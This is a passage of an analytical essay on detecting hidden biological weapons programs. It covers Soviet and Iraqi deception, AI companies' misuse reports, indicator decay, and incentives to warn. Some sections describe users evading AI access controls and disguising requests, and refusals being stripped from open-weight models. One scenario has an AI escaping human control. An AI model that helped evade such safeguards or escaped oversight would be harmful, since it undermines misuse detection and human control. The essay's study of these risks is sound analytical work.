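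The political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks and found that each time, officials had trusted their general assumptions over specific signs of an attack. He wanted analysts to give the specific signs more weight. Heuer thinks this may be right on average, but he objects that Ben-Zvi left out the occasions when analysts had correctly dismissed alarming signs as bluffs or manoeuvres. Always following Ben-Zvi's advice would produce more false alarms.

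He recommends that analysts include deception among the rival hypotheses they test. When a subject is too large for one person, he suggests that a separate staff examine the possibility of deception. Whaley noticed that analysts who identified dummy tanks or aircraft used the discovery only to correct their maps of the real ones. They did not study the pattern of dummies for clues about what the enemy wanted them to believe.

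### Biopreparat's medicines were real

When the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, a Soviet diplomat said his country had no biological weapons and was doing nothing the treaty prohibited. Biopreparat supported this lie much better than secrecy alone could have, because its cover was partly true. Smithson writes that many of its facilities also made veterinary and pharmaceutical products, some for export. Checking whether such a plant made medicines would have confirmed its cover story.

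Because of their "nuclear blindness", many Western officials also saw no need to look for a second explanation of the growing Soviet biotechnology industry.

Soviet officials misled many of their own scientists too. Most recruits took jobs studying subjects such as how a virus causes disease. Officials told those who gained higher clearance that the work was for defence against an aggressive American program. Only scientists cleared to the next level learned that it was offensive, and few ever knew everything that even their own institute did. This secrecy meant foreigners could learn less by talking to them. A scientist who told a foreign colleague that an institute did only defensive research might have been lying, or might have been honestly repeating what managers had said.

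After Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, Soviet leaders could no longer rely on general denials, because he had named institutes. According to Smithson, the Politburo approved a plan to invite British and American visitors only to sites that staff had carefully cleaned. In a separate document, Gorbachev stipulated that weapons development and production should resume after the visits. Staff at the chosen sites memorised cover stories and hid movable incriminating items.

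British and American experts visited seven research, development and production sites in 1991, 1993 and 1994, and still saw much that did not fit what their hosts told them. They saw chambers for testing aerosols and explosions, buildings with protective earth banks, and laboratories with much stricter containment than the described work needed. They also concluded that their hosts were misrepresenting research on plague.

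Defensive research may also need a test chamber, so finding one does not prove that a laboratory makes weapons. The visitors had stronger evidence than a list of suspicious equipment because they only had to check each building against the purpose their hosts claimed for it. Analysts with only a satellite photograph have to consider every civilian use a building might have.

Pasechnik had also already told the inspectors' governments what sort of work to expect. Most inspectors would lack that advantage, and it is hard to know how much these inspectors would have noticed without him.

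The visits did little to reassure the Soviet side. A Soviet team began a return visit to American facilities in December 1991, and the Soviet Union collapsed before the team got home. Military leaders in Moscow then asked Ken Alibek and other senior scientists for reports that would help persuade Boris Yeltsin to keep the program and continue hiding it.

### Iraq's declarations and its suppliers' records

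UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than the visitors to Soviet sites, because the Security Council had ordered Iraq to disarm after the 1991 war. Even so, Iraq hid its biological weapons program for four years. Saddam Hussein approved a civilian role for Al Hakam, the main production site that the wartime bombing had missed. Scientists there and at Salman Pak had to sign a document saying they would be executed if they revealed how far the program had got.

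Smithson writes that some inspectors recognised from the first biological inspection that Iraq was not telling the truth. But they could not tell from this what Iraq had made, and Iraqi officials had a civilian explanation for each site.

The inspectors made progress by comparing Iraq's declarations with its suppliers' records. Iraq had bought nutrients for growing bacteria under the cover story that they were for health ministry facilities. The records showed that it had imported about 39 tons, most of it in 1988, although its hospitals needed well under a ton a year. Iraqi officials said that the ministry had ordered too much by mistake and that rioters had destroyed some of it after the war. Both events were possible, but together they were a much less likely explanation than a weapons program, and the inspectors still could not account for many tons.

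On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. In August, Hussein Kamel, who had directed the program and was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted to the weapons as well.

The suppliers' records were useful because they gave inspectors a second account of Iraq's purchases, one that Iraq could not alter. The companies had kept the records for ordinary business reasons and, unlike Iraq, had no reason to lie about the purchases.

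Access to the sites also helped analysts interpret evidence collected from a distance. American photo interpreters at first objected when the inspectors' findings contradicted their reading of aerial images. Rolf Ekeus, who led the inspections, arranged for the two groups to study the images together. According to Smithson, the interpretations improved after inspectors explained how the images differed from what they had seen on the ground.

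### Weapons that no longer existed

Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it had destroyed its biological weapons, and for years foreign governments could not tell whether any remained. Some of Iraq's own generals believed it still had weapons of mass destruction until Saddam Hussein told them it did not, shortly before the 2003 invasion.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to keep Iran uncertain about Iraq's weapons. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he refused to let inspectors return. Smithson quotes him telling officers as early as 1984, when Iraq did have chemical weapons, that threatening to use a weapon could achieve more than using it.

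Scholars disagree about how deliberate the ambiguity was. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the Iraqi regime had trouble proving its innocence even when it wanted to, because it had lied to inspectors, had destroyed weapons without keeping good evidence, and could face new punishment if it admitted more about the past. Fearful officials also kept hiding things without clear orders from the top. This account does not rule out a wish to frighten Iran, and both explanations may apply at different times.

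Iraq behaved as though it had something to hide even after it had given up its banned weapons. Obstruction could mean that a government still had weapons, wanted its enemies to think so, or feared what inspectors would learn about its past. The 2002 American estimate relied too heavily on the first explanation.

### Five cases reported by Anthropic

Analysts face much the same ambiguity when people hide how they use AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of biological research with both peaceful and potentially harmful uses. The users were working scientists, or services that resold access to scientists, in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. They got around the controls meant to exclude them, and some disguised the purpose of their work. Several projects had state support or links to a state laboratory, and one research plan involved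 a military institute.

Anthropic banned the accounts but did not conclude that the scientists were making weapons. "We do not assert that they intended harm," it wrote. It sees the cases as evidence that researchers linked to certain states want to use American AI models for sensitive work.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. This review is more helpful than the five cases for judging what hidden locations mean, because it included routine work, while Anthropic selected the cases for being especially notable.

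People in a region that a service excludes must hide their location to use it, whether they are studying crop diseases or developing a weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 scientists in such a region use Claude and one of them is working on a weapon. All 1,000 hide their location, so hiding has a diagnostic value of 1, and the odds that any particular user is the weapon maker remain 1 to 999. Hiding would be somewhat more informative where Claude is available, because fewer people there need to do it, although some do so for privacy.

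A disguised purpose is probably stronger evidence than a hidden location, but it can have innocent explanations. Scientists may disguise their purpose to protect unpublished ideas, or because they fear that an automated filter will refuse a legitimate question. A military connection is also relevant, but many armies do lawful research on protecting their troops from disease. An official would need to know how often these signs appear in ordinary projects to judge how much weight to give them, and Anthropic does not give that figure.

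Anthropic compares its problem with Biopreparat and suggests that some researchers who use its models may not know the real aim of their work. It also argues that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users, while more capable ones can make their requests look beneficial. Both points are plausible, but they make suspicion of a user very hard to disprove. If an innocent-looking request could come from an honest scientist, a skilled liar or a scientist whose managers are lying, it cannot clear anyone. Heuer described this trap, and American analysts fell into it when they treated years of fruitless searches in Iraq as a sign that weapons were well hidden.

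Anthropic concludes that software filters cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. It therefore wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programs for trusted users, and to rely more on information about accounts and institutions. This may reduce the problem for the company, but a government would still have to judge the intent of a real scientist at a real institute.

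Outsiders cannot verify the account because the company withheld the names of the countries and institutions and did not publish the conversations. Independent biologists therefore cannot judge whether the projects were unusual for their fields, and nobody outside the company can check how investigators linked accounts to institutions or sorted the 35 efforts. The company also has its own reasons for publishing such cases.

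Anthropic says that identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. That is a good reason to keep their names from the public, but a few outside specialists could still review the evidence in confidence. The company says it shared its findings on the first case with government authorities and other AI companies, so some officials may be able to check that one. Secrecy of this kind has caused mistakes before, as when British officials kept a faulty report on Iraq from their own technical experts.

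### What has exposed hidden programs?

Insiders, physical access and inconsistencies between independent records did far more to expose the Soviet and Iraqi programs than signs analysts could see from a distance. These kinds of evidence often reinforced each other. Pasechnik's information gave visitors to Soviet sites something to check. Suppliers' records had already forced Iraq to make some admissions, and Hussein Kamel's defection forced it to admit more.

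Insiders can explain what people in a building intend to do, which photographs cannot show. But Curveball also claimed to be an insider, so an insider's account is most valuable when it leads to something others can examine, as Pasechnik's did.

Access depends on consent or on outside pressure, and a government that grants it can choose the sites and prepare the staff. The Soviet visits show that visitors who know the work well can still learn from prepared sites.

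Comparing records requires at least one that the suspected government does not control. Anthropic argues that AI companies now have information about real research that governments and international bodies lack. A foreign laboratory cannot rewrite an AI company's records, just as Iraq could not rewrite its suppliers' invoices. But the invoices were strong evidence because they contradicted a specific claim Iraq had made. A conversation about dual-use research contradicts no claim if the laboratory's government has never said what the laboratory does, or has openly described the same research as vaccine work.

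## Why do indicators stop working over time?

Indicator decay is the loss of an indicator's diagnostic value over time. It can happen even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone, and it has three main causes. People may switch to a method that no longer leaves the sign. They may learn that somebody is watching for the sign and avoid leaving it. Or innocent people may start leaving the same sign, until it is common everywhere.

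A rare warning sign can lose much of its value without anyone noticing when innocent activity that produces it becomes more common. In the invented military example, a report that the army was setting up its wartime command had a diagnostic value of 50, because such reports came in only 0.1 percent of quiet months. If the army starts rehearsing the procedure and such reports come in 1 percent of quiet months, the value drops to 5, and a report raises the chance of an attack to about 5 percent instead of 34 percent. Analysts would still get a false report only about once in eight years, so each one might seem as alarming as before.

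### Imports, papers and laboratories

New methods can weaken an indicator, as happened with Iraq's purchases of nutrients for growing bacteria. Iraq had trouble importing these supplies in 1990, so its scientists developed a way to make them from local materials. According to Smithson, the aim was to get around sanctions and restart the weapons program later. A revived program might therefore have left no import records, although the older records remained good evidence of the old program.

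Scientific publications are harder to interpret. Reviews of Soviet papers had helped American analysts in the 1980s. Serguei Popov, the former Soviet weapons scientist, later noticed that his old colleagues were publishing only a few "lousy, lousy papers", and took this as a sign that the old secrecy had returned. If he was right, outsiders had lost a source of information, although the loss was itself a clue. But Russian science also lost much of its funding in the 1990s, which could also explain the poor output. Ken Alibek, on the other hand, worried when scientists at a former Biopreparat institute did publish work on altered anthrax bacteria. Each man may have been right about the case he knew, but analysts who find both publication and silence suspicious cannot learn much from either.

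As biotechnology has spread worldwide, many warning signs have become more common among innocent people. Expertise that would once have drawn attention to a few institutes is now ordinary in universities and companies around the world. Giordano (2025), in *Bold New Bioweapons*, contrasts the fairly centralised, state-run science of the early 1970s with today's decentralised and multinational research, and argues that the tools for detecting biological threats "remain largely rooted in 20th-century frameworks". His essay shows the direction of this change but does not measure its size.

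Warning manuals recommend reviewing indicator lists because indicators can stop working. The CIA's training aid on surprise calls for regular reassessment, while Heuer and Pherson's handbook lists stability as a quality of a good indicator, because analysts need to compare one period with another. This advice conflicts somewhat, since analysts who keep replacing indicators can't see trends. Reviews also need new evidence, but decades may pass between confirmed biological weapons programs.

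### How long do indicators last in cyber defence?

Cyber defence, unlike the search for biological weapons programs, has enough past cases for researchers to measure how indicators decay. Defenders share "indicators of compromise", which the internet technical document *Indicators of Compromise* (RFC Editor, 2023) defines as observable artefacts relating to attackers or their activities. Typical examples are the internet address of a server an attacker has used and the digital fingerprint of a malicious file.

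Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Can IOCs Impose Cost?*, searched about a year of traffic records from government networks for indicators from two leading commercial suppliers. The search covered up to 50 days before and after each indicator's publication. About 248,000 indicators appeared at least once, and 81 percent of these appeared only before publication. The median last sighting came 27 days before customers received the indicator. Just 1.2 percent appeared only after publication, when customers could have caught the activity from the start.

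Nearly all these indicators came from one supplier, and the researchers could not check whether each sighting was a real attack. The cause of the decay is also uncertain. The chance of seeing a given indicator on any day was 3.2 percentage points lower after publication, but sightings had already been falling for weeks. Attackers may have finished with those servers, or they may have learned to expect exposure and now change servers before anyone reports them. In the second case, routinely publishing indicators shortens the time they stay useful, even if no single publication does.

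Indicator lifetimes also seem to vary greatly between attackers. SANS Institute's *Adversary-Aware IOC Retention* (2025) found that the web domains of one Russian group lasted a median of 40 days and those of a Chinese group lasted an average of 591 days, and it therefore argues against a single expiry date for all indicators. The samples were small, at 91 and 30 domains, and a few very long-lived domains can pull an average far above the median. The Chinese cases also dated from 2014 to 2018 and the Russian ones from 2023 and 2024, so some of the difference may reflect the period rather than the group.

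Old indicators can do harm if defenders keep using them. DShield's *IOC's turning into IOOI's* describes alerts about innocent customers who had "inherited" an internet address from an attacker, sometimes within hours. Netresec's *Optimizing IOC Retention Time* warns that watching for too many outdated indicators can prevent defenders from noticing real intrusions.

These lifetimes would be a poor guide to biological weapons programs, because an attacker can replace a server in minutes but a state cannot move a laboratory so easily. Bouwman and colleagues conclude that defenders should search stored records for past attacks, because many indicators arrive too late to stop current ones. This lesson is more useful for weapons programs, and inspectors in Iraq did much the same with seven-year-old suppliers' invoices.

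### Skill as a sign of who is responsible

Cyber investigators used to treat technical skill as a clue to an attacker's identity, since only states and a few criminal groups could run complex operations. AI has weakened that clue. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. The least skilled users used about 16 different attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so counting techniques barely distinguished the two groups.

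Anthropic found that the stage at which attackers used AI was a better sign of how dangerous they were. The more dangerous attackers relied on AI for the difficult work after breaking into a network. But the company wrote that this sign was "already eroding" because less skilled attackers were starting to do the same. It expects the software that attackers build to link the stages of an attack to be a more durable sign.

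In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic wrote that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind a cyber operation. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy had all run campaigns against many victims, work that would have needed teams of skilled people a year earlier. Other clues still worked, and Anthropic linked the spy to Russia partly through language, methods and choice of targets.

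These are only the attackers Anthropic caught using its own models, and the most skilled may have avoided detection. The same change will probably come more slowly in biology, where someone still has to do the laboratory work. But a well-written research plan is already weaker evidence of an expert team than it was a few years ago.

### Thresholds that models have overtaken

Indicators based on AI tests become less useful as models improve. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says it cannot give that assurance about its current models.

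Anthropic's judgments became less certain during 2026. The company separates a model's help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from its help with novel ones (CB-2). In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards.

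The threshold for novel weapons then changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people of concern. Since August it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might give such people significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the models met the old one.

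The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording considers only whether AI can replace experts and leaves out other ways it could help. The change has some merit, because "significantly" is vague and replacing an expert is easier to test. But when a company rewords a threshold just as its models approach it, its verdicts become hard to compare over time, so outsiders have good reason to ask for a verdict under both wordings.

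Testing has also become slower. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a model released in September, notes that Anthropic's finding that the model fell short of CB-2 depended on evaluations that require a lot of human work. Such evaluations can be more realistic than automated ones, but they are harder to repeat for every new model.

### A warning sign that came five years early

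The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about solving laboratory problems.

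Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the estimated risk should then have risen fivefold, but it apparently did not. In a later survey of 77 experts and forecasters by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median was again 0.3 percent. After they learned that AI had not clearly helped novices in Active Site's laboratory trial, the median fell to 0.2 percent among those who answered a second time. The comparison is rough, because the panels were different and the later survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

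One possible explanation is that the experts in 2025 imagined an AI of the 2030s, which would be good at many other things by the time it passed the test. A model that passed early but was still poor at guiding a beginner was less worrying. On this view, the test was a reasonable indicator when the experts chose it but lost value because models improved faster at written questions than at practical help. People may also find it easier to say that a distant event would alarm them than to be alarmed when it happens. The surveys do not show which explanation is right, and an official who had tied a policy to the test would have faced the same doubt in April 2025.

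### Models that nobody can monitor

In the 2025 study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent in a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make a live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if companies made their models' safeguards harder to bypass and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. But the lower estimate also assumed that developers would be required to keep the most advanced models closed, meaning that no one could download them.

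The best open-weight models now trail the leading closed ones by only months. Developers cannot monitor a downloaded model, ban its users or withdraw it, so Anthropic could not have found its five cases if the scientists had used an open model. If the gap stays this small, and is similar in biology, then in 2027 open models could reach the level that worried Anthropic in June 2026.

Users can also remove an open model's tendency to refuse. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained the company's open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology, to learn what a hostile user might achieve. They reported that the altered model beat human experts on one written test but fell short of them at finding faults in laboratory procedures. It performed about as well as existing open models, so the researchers concluded that releasing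 gpt-oss would add little risk.

Comparing a new model with those already available is a fair way to judge a single release, because withholding one model does not remove the others. But every release raises the baseline for the next comparison, so many small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any developer finding that its own model made much difference.

Open models also make a company's own records harder to interpret. After Anthropic banned the accounts in one of its five cases, the operator of the service involved returned within days and began sending biology questions to other, more permissive models. A fall in suspicious requests to Claude could therefore mean that fewer people are doing worrying research, or only that the people doing it have switched to other models.

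### Should indicators be public?

Publishing an indicator lets more people use it and criticise it. Biologists can point out that a supposedly suspicious practice is routine in their field. DNA suppliers and AI companies hold many of the relevant records, and they cannot search for signs nobody has told them about. Keeping an indicator secret does not stop new technology or growing innocent use from making it outdated, and it leaves fewer people able to notice.

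The argument for keeping an indicator list secret is that the people being watched can read a published list and find substitutes for purchases that attract attention. In biology, a detailed list might also show a would-be weapon maker which capabilities to seek.

Cyber defenders have sometimes published indicators because they expect attackers to react. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, began releasing details of hostile hackers' tools in 2018, partly to make the hackers spend time and money replacing them. Bouwman and colleagues found only modest evidence that publication has this effect. They add that if attackers now constantly replace their tools for fear of exposure, their higher costs benefit everyone, including people who never buy the indicators. That reasoning is less reassuring for biological weapons, because a government that loses sight of a program may not find it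 again for years.

The case for publication is strongest for technology indicators. A weapon maker cannot change how well a commercial model scores on a test, so publishing the result gives away little, provided that developers do not train their models on the questions. The case for publishing program indicators depends largely on how hard each sign is to avoid. A group can easily reword a question to a chatbot, but a large state program would have much more difficulty operating without staff and buildings.

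Anthropic described what the users in its five cases did, so that other companies could recognise similar behaviour, but did not identify the users. US Cyber Command also now shares more information directly with companies instead of announcing it publicly. Such limited sharing reveals less, but it also means fewer people can notice when an indicator is wrong or out of date.

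## What do analysts, agencies and AI companies gain or lose by warning?

Whoever decides whether the evidence is strong enough to raise an alarm can lose a job, influence or customers by raising a false alarm or by missing a real threat. How much evidence they demand depends partly on which mistake they expect others to punish more.

In the invented military example, 10 attacks occur in 1,000 months. An analyst who warns whenever the army cancels leave will catch 8 of them and raise 198 false alarms. An analyst who waits for a report of a wartime command will raise about one false alarm but miss nine or ten attacks.

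Suppose the analyst thinks only about their own career. Cancelled leave makes the odds of an attack 4 to 99, so warning is worthwhile only if a missed attack would hurt the analyst about 25 times as much as a false alarm. After a report of a wartime command, the odds are 50 to 99, and a missed attack need only hurt about twice as much. An analyst who would lose the same promotion either way would still keep quiet, because an attack remains less likely than not. Warning would be better for the country, though, because a surprise attack could kill thousands of people, while a false alarm mostly costs money.

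### How blame moves the bar

In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011) call the usual pattern of blame "accountability ping-pong". Critics accused American agencies of failing to connect pieces of evidence after September 2001, and of drawing too many connections after the Iraq war. Tetlock and Mellers argue that an agency blamed for a miss lowers its threshold for warning, gets a reputation for false alarms, and then raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely.

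Changing the threshold for issuing a warning only trades missed threats for false alarms, or the reverse. To reduce both, analysts need better information or better methods. Tetlock and Mellers fear that constant blame discourages agencies from looking for these, because agencies facing blame put their effort into defending past judgments. They acknowledge that nobody knows how accurate the agencies are or how much better they could become.

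The pattern fits Iraq, where analysts underestimated the weapons programs in 1991 and overestimated them in 2002. It also fits Israel in 1973, when a false alarm in May weakened the case for mobilising in October. But these cases are famous failures, so they don't show how agencies usually respond to criticism, and Curveball might have misled analysts whatever standard of evidence they had used.

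Fear of blame may lead the same agency to warn too readily about biological weapons when the suspect is a terrorist and too reluctantly when it is a state. Tetlock and Mellers note that few politicians want to be seen tolerating any risk of missing a radiological bomb in an American city, although eliminating that risk would require unlimited false alarms. Politicians probably feel the same about a terrorist with a pathogen. But accusing a state can damage relations for years, and the Iraq case has made other governments harder to convince.

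Analysts who fear both kinds of blame can also write forecasts too vague to be wrong. Tetlock and Mellers invent a typical forecast about North Korea that would look correct whether the new leader changed nothing, attacked Seoul or fell in a coup. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) gives a real example. In 1951 an American estimate described a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, asked his colleagues on the board responsible for such estimates what the phrase meant, and their answers ranged from a 20 percent to an 80 percent chance.

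Company warnings can be just as hard to check. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that Dario Amodei told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. No such attack has followed, but that does not show Amodei was wrong, because his forecast was about what AI could make possible.

### Keeping score

Forecasts are easier to check when they include numerical probabilities. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability in internal versions of their reports. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. Experts from outside the analysts'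 division then checked what had happened.

In 94 percent of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that did not. The statistics Mandel and Barnes report imply that always giving the more common answer would have been right only about 60 percent of the time. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. About a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities were too vague to score clearly, but accuracy remained high when Mandel and Barnes included them with partial credit.

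The analysts erred mainly by being underconfident. Their forecasts would have been more accurate if, for example, they had written 90 percent where they wrote 75. Adjusting all the forecasts this way cut their average error, measured against how often the events happened, from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes worked out the adjustment from the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help less with new ones.

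The analysts were more underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers, as would be expected if they feared blame. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend their work to sceptical readers made the analysts cautious. But they gave few forecasts close to 50 percent, so they were not simply hedging.

A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined forecasts that used words such as "likely" instead of numbers. The 2,013 forecasts that researchers could score were again accurate and underconfident. But Mandel and Irwin (2021) found in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that much of this accuracy is lost if readers have to guess what the words mean. They also report that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts.

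These results are encouraging for ordinary political forecasting, but they are weak evidence that analysts can find hidden weapons programs. Most of the Canadian forecasts proved right or wrong within about a year, whereas Western governments did not learn what Biopreparat was until more than 15 years after its creation. Programs are also rare, so an analyst who always answered "no program" would score very well while missing every one. If a warning leads a government to close its program quietly, the warning may look like a mistake.

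Tetlock and Mellers cite research suggesting that experts develop reliable intuition when they face the same problem repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Officers who direct drone strikes get such practice, but analysts predicting a change of leader in North Korea do not. An agency could still score its biological weapons analysts on related questions that will be settled soon, such as whether a government will admit visitors to a disputed site. The scores would show which analysts tend to be overconfident, although someone who predicts diplomacy well may not be good at recognising a weapons laboratory.

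### Corrections from outside

Analysts can get faster feedback from people who have visited the places they study, but they may not welcome it. The American photo interpreters who at first rejected UN inspectors' findings in Iraq may have been protecting their reputations. They also had a legitimate reason for doubt, because Iraqi officials were lying to the inspectors.

The joint sessions that Rolf Ekeus arranged helped in either case. The interpreters could question the inspectors directly and probably found it easier to change their own minds in a working meeting than after a public rebuke. The inspectors also had reason to stay on good terms with the United States. Smithson notes that it supplied them with satellite images and that they could request flights by U-2 spy planes.

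Whether a government needs a separate warning office is an old dispute. Proctor writes that warning requires attention to unlikely possibilities, whereas analysts usually choose the most likely outcome and maintain it as an agreed line. Analysts who have defended that line for years have something to lose by abandoning it, as Israeli analysts had in 1973, while a separate office can assess the evidence afresh.

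A staff whose only job is to warn has an incentive to find threats, and other officials may learn to ignore it. The United States had a national intelligence officer for warning from 1979 until 2011, when it abolished the post. Defenders of abolishing it argue that every analyst should be responsible for warning, though a duty that everyone shares is easy to neglect. But a separate office does not ensure that leaders will listen. Israeli military intelligence created a devil's advocate unit after the 1973 war, and the unit still existed when Hamas attacked in 2023.

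### American offices since 2025

Warning offices have trouble defending their budgets because a quiet year looks much the same whether the office is working well or has nothing to do. After 1969, governments closed their biological weapons desks when the threat seemed to have passed.

The United States recently made such cuts and then began to reverse some of them. By the end of Joe Biden's presidency, up to 30 people worked on biological security at the White House, according to former officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Staff cuts early in Donald Trump's second term depleted that expertise. By August 2026 the White House was trying to strengthen its defences again, partly because of AI. The following month, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026)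 still urged Trump to restore White House capacity and update national strategies.

The intelligence agencies have changed too. In April 2026, Intelligence Online's *Comment le renseignement américain s'attaque au défi des biotechnologies* reported that the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center was in its last weeks. The center was part of the office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American agencies. In June, the acting director removed roughly 50 people from that office within days, according to DiMolfetta's *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (2026) adds that staff on loan from other agencies had apparently returned to them.

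Critics in Myre's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026) say that Trump is dismantling much of what the government built after September 2001. The effect on biological warning is less clear. Intelligence Online reports that the agencies were reorganising to cover biological threats better, and specialists may work as well in their home agencies as in a central office. The greater risk is that fewer people will be responsible for comparing what different agencies know, a major weakness in 2001.

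Dismissals can also affect the analysts who remain. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, removed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates. Weeks earlier, the council had contradicted Trump's claims about links between Venezuela's government and a criminal gang. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Whatever the reason, other analysts could reasonably conclude that they might lose their jobs over an unwelcome judgment.

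### Why AI companies speak or stay silent

The German Marshall Fund's *Biological Intelligence in the AI Era* points out that much of the expertise and data on biological threats now belongs to biotechnology companies, AI developers and cloud providers rather than governments. An AI company may be the only organisation outside a laboratory that has seen a particular research plan.

Companies have several reasons to disclose what they find. Some of their staff feel a duty to prevent an attack. Disclosure can also influence policy. The German Marshall Fund notes that several leading AI companies signed an open letter urging American lawmakers to strengthen safeguards against AI-enabled biological weapons. Disclosure may also help a company build a reputation for safety by showing that it looks for misuse and stops it.

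That last motive makes people suspicious. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, reports accusations that AI companies spread panic to show how powerful their models are. One critic on X complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeats it without asking questions. Anthropic says it disrupted every operation described in its September 2026 report and recorded the lessons, hoping to improve its defences. Both accounts could be true, since an accurate disclosure can also be good publicity.

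Critics have reason to question the evidence in the cases AI companies publish. In one case, Anthropic found a grant application to study a mosquito-borne virus suspicious partly because of an institution it did not name. Companies also have more reason to publicise misuse they stopped than misuse they missed, so published cases may make their monitoring look better than it is.

Companies also have strong reasons to stay silent. A written record that a company knew about a danger could help people who later sue it. Banning honest scientists loses customers and may slow medical research. In its report, Anthropic told Combs's readers that "we want our models to be useful for scientific research". Customers also expect privacy, and American law limits when many online services may voluntarily give customers' messages to the government. The law makes an exception for emergencies that threaten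 death or serious injury, but a suspicious research plan with no victim or date might not qualify.

A case of ordinary violence shows how difficult the decision to warn can be. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user's account over violent content. It considered telling the police but decided the case did not meet its standard of a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then loosened its criteria for contacting the police, much as Tetlock and Mellers would predict after a missed threat. The new criteria may be better, but we cannot tell from one case how many harmless users the company will now report.

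Competition gives AI companies more reason to stay silent about misuse. A company that looks carefully for misuse and publishes what it finds may get worse headlines than a rival that barely looks. A lack of reports from a company is therefore poor evidence that nobody is misusing its models.

### Other ways for the evidence to get out

Wasil and colleagues propose several ways for the US government to learn of a danger without relying on a company's leaders to report it. Officials would regularly interview employees at the leading AI companies, as they do in nuclear security and aviation. At least one government hotline would have staff trained to recognise AI emergencies. Auditors with access to sensitive information would work inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants.

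The proposals address a problem in one of their imagined scenarios, in which employees fear that a new AI system could escape human control but do not know whom to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously. An employee who finds a worrying set of biology conversations could face the same problem. These scenarios help find gaps, but they are not evidence that the remedies would work.

Employees of AI companies have also faced obstacles to warning. In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing their vested shares. The company apologised and dropped the requirement. Soon afterwards, current and former employees of several AI companies published an open letter arguing that ordinary whistleblower laws protected them too little, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet regulated. California's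 2025 law on advanced AI now protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

Such protection would help someone at an AI company report what the company has seen, but it would not reach the scientists inside a secret weapons program, who know much more. Smithson writes that many Soviet scientists objected to their work but felt they could not leave without extreme consequences, and had no free press or independent legislature to turn to.

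Independent evaluators may hesitate to embarrass a company that pays them or controls their access, and the auditors in the White House Accord report to the company's own board. Government inspectors depend less on the company, but they may come to share its outlook if they work beside the same people for years. Moving inspectors periodically reduces that risk but loses some of their knowledge of the company.

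### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

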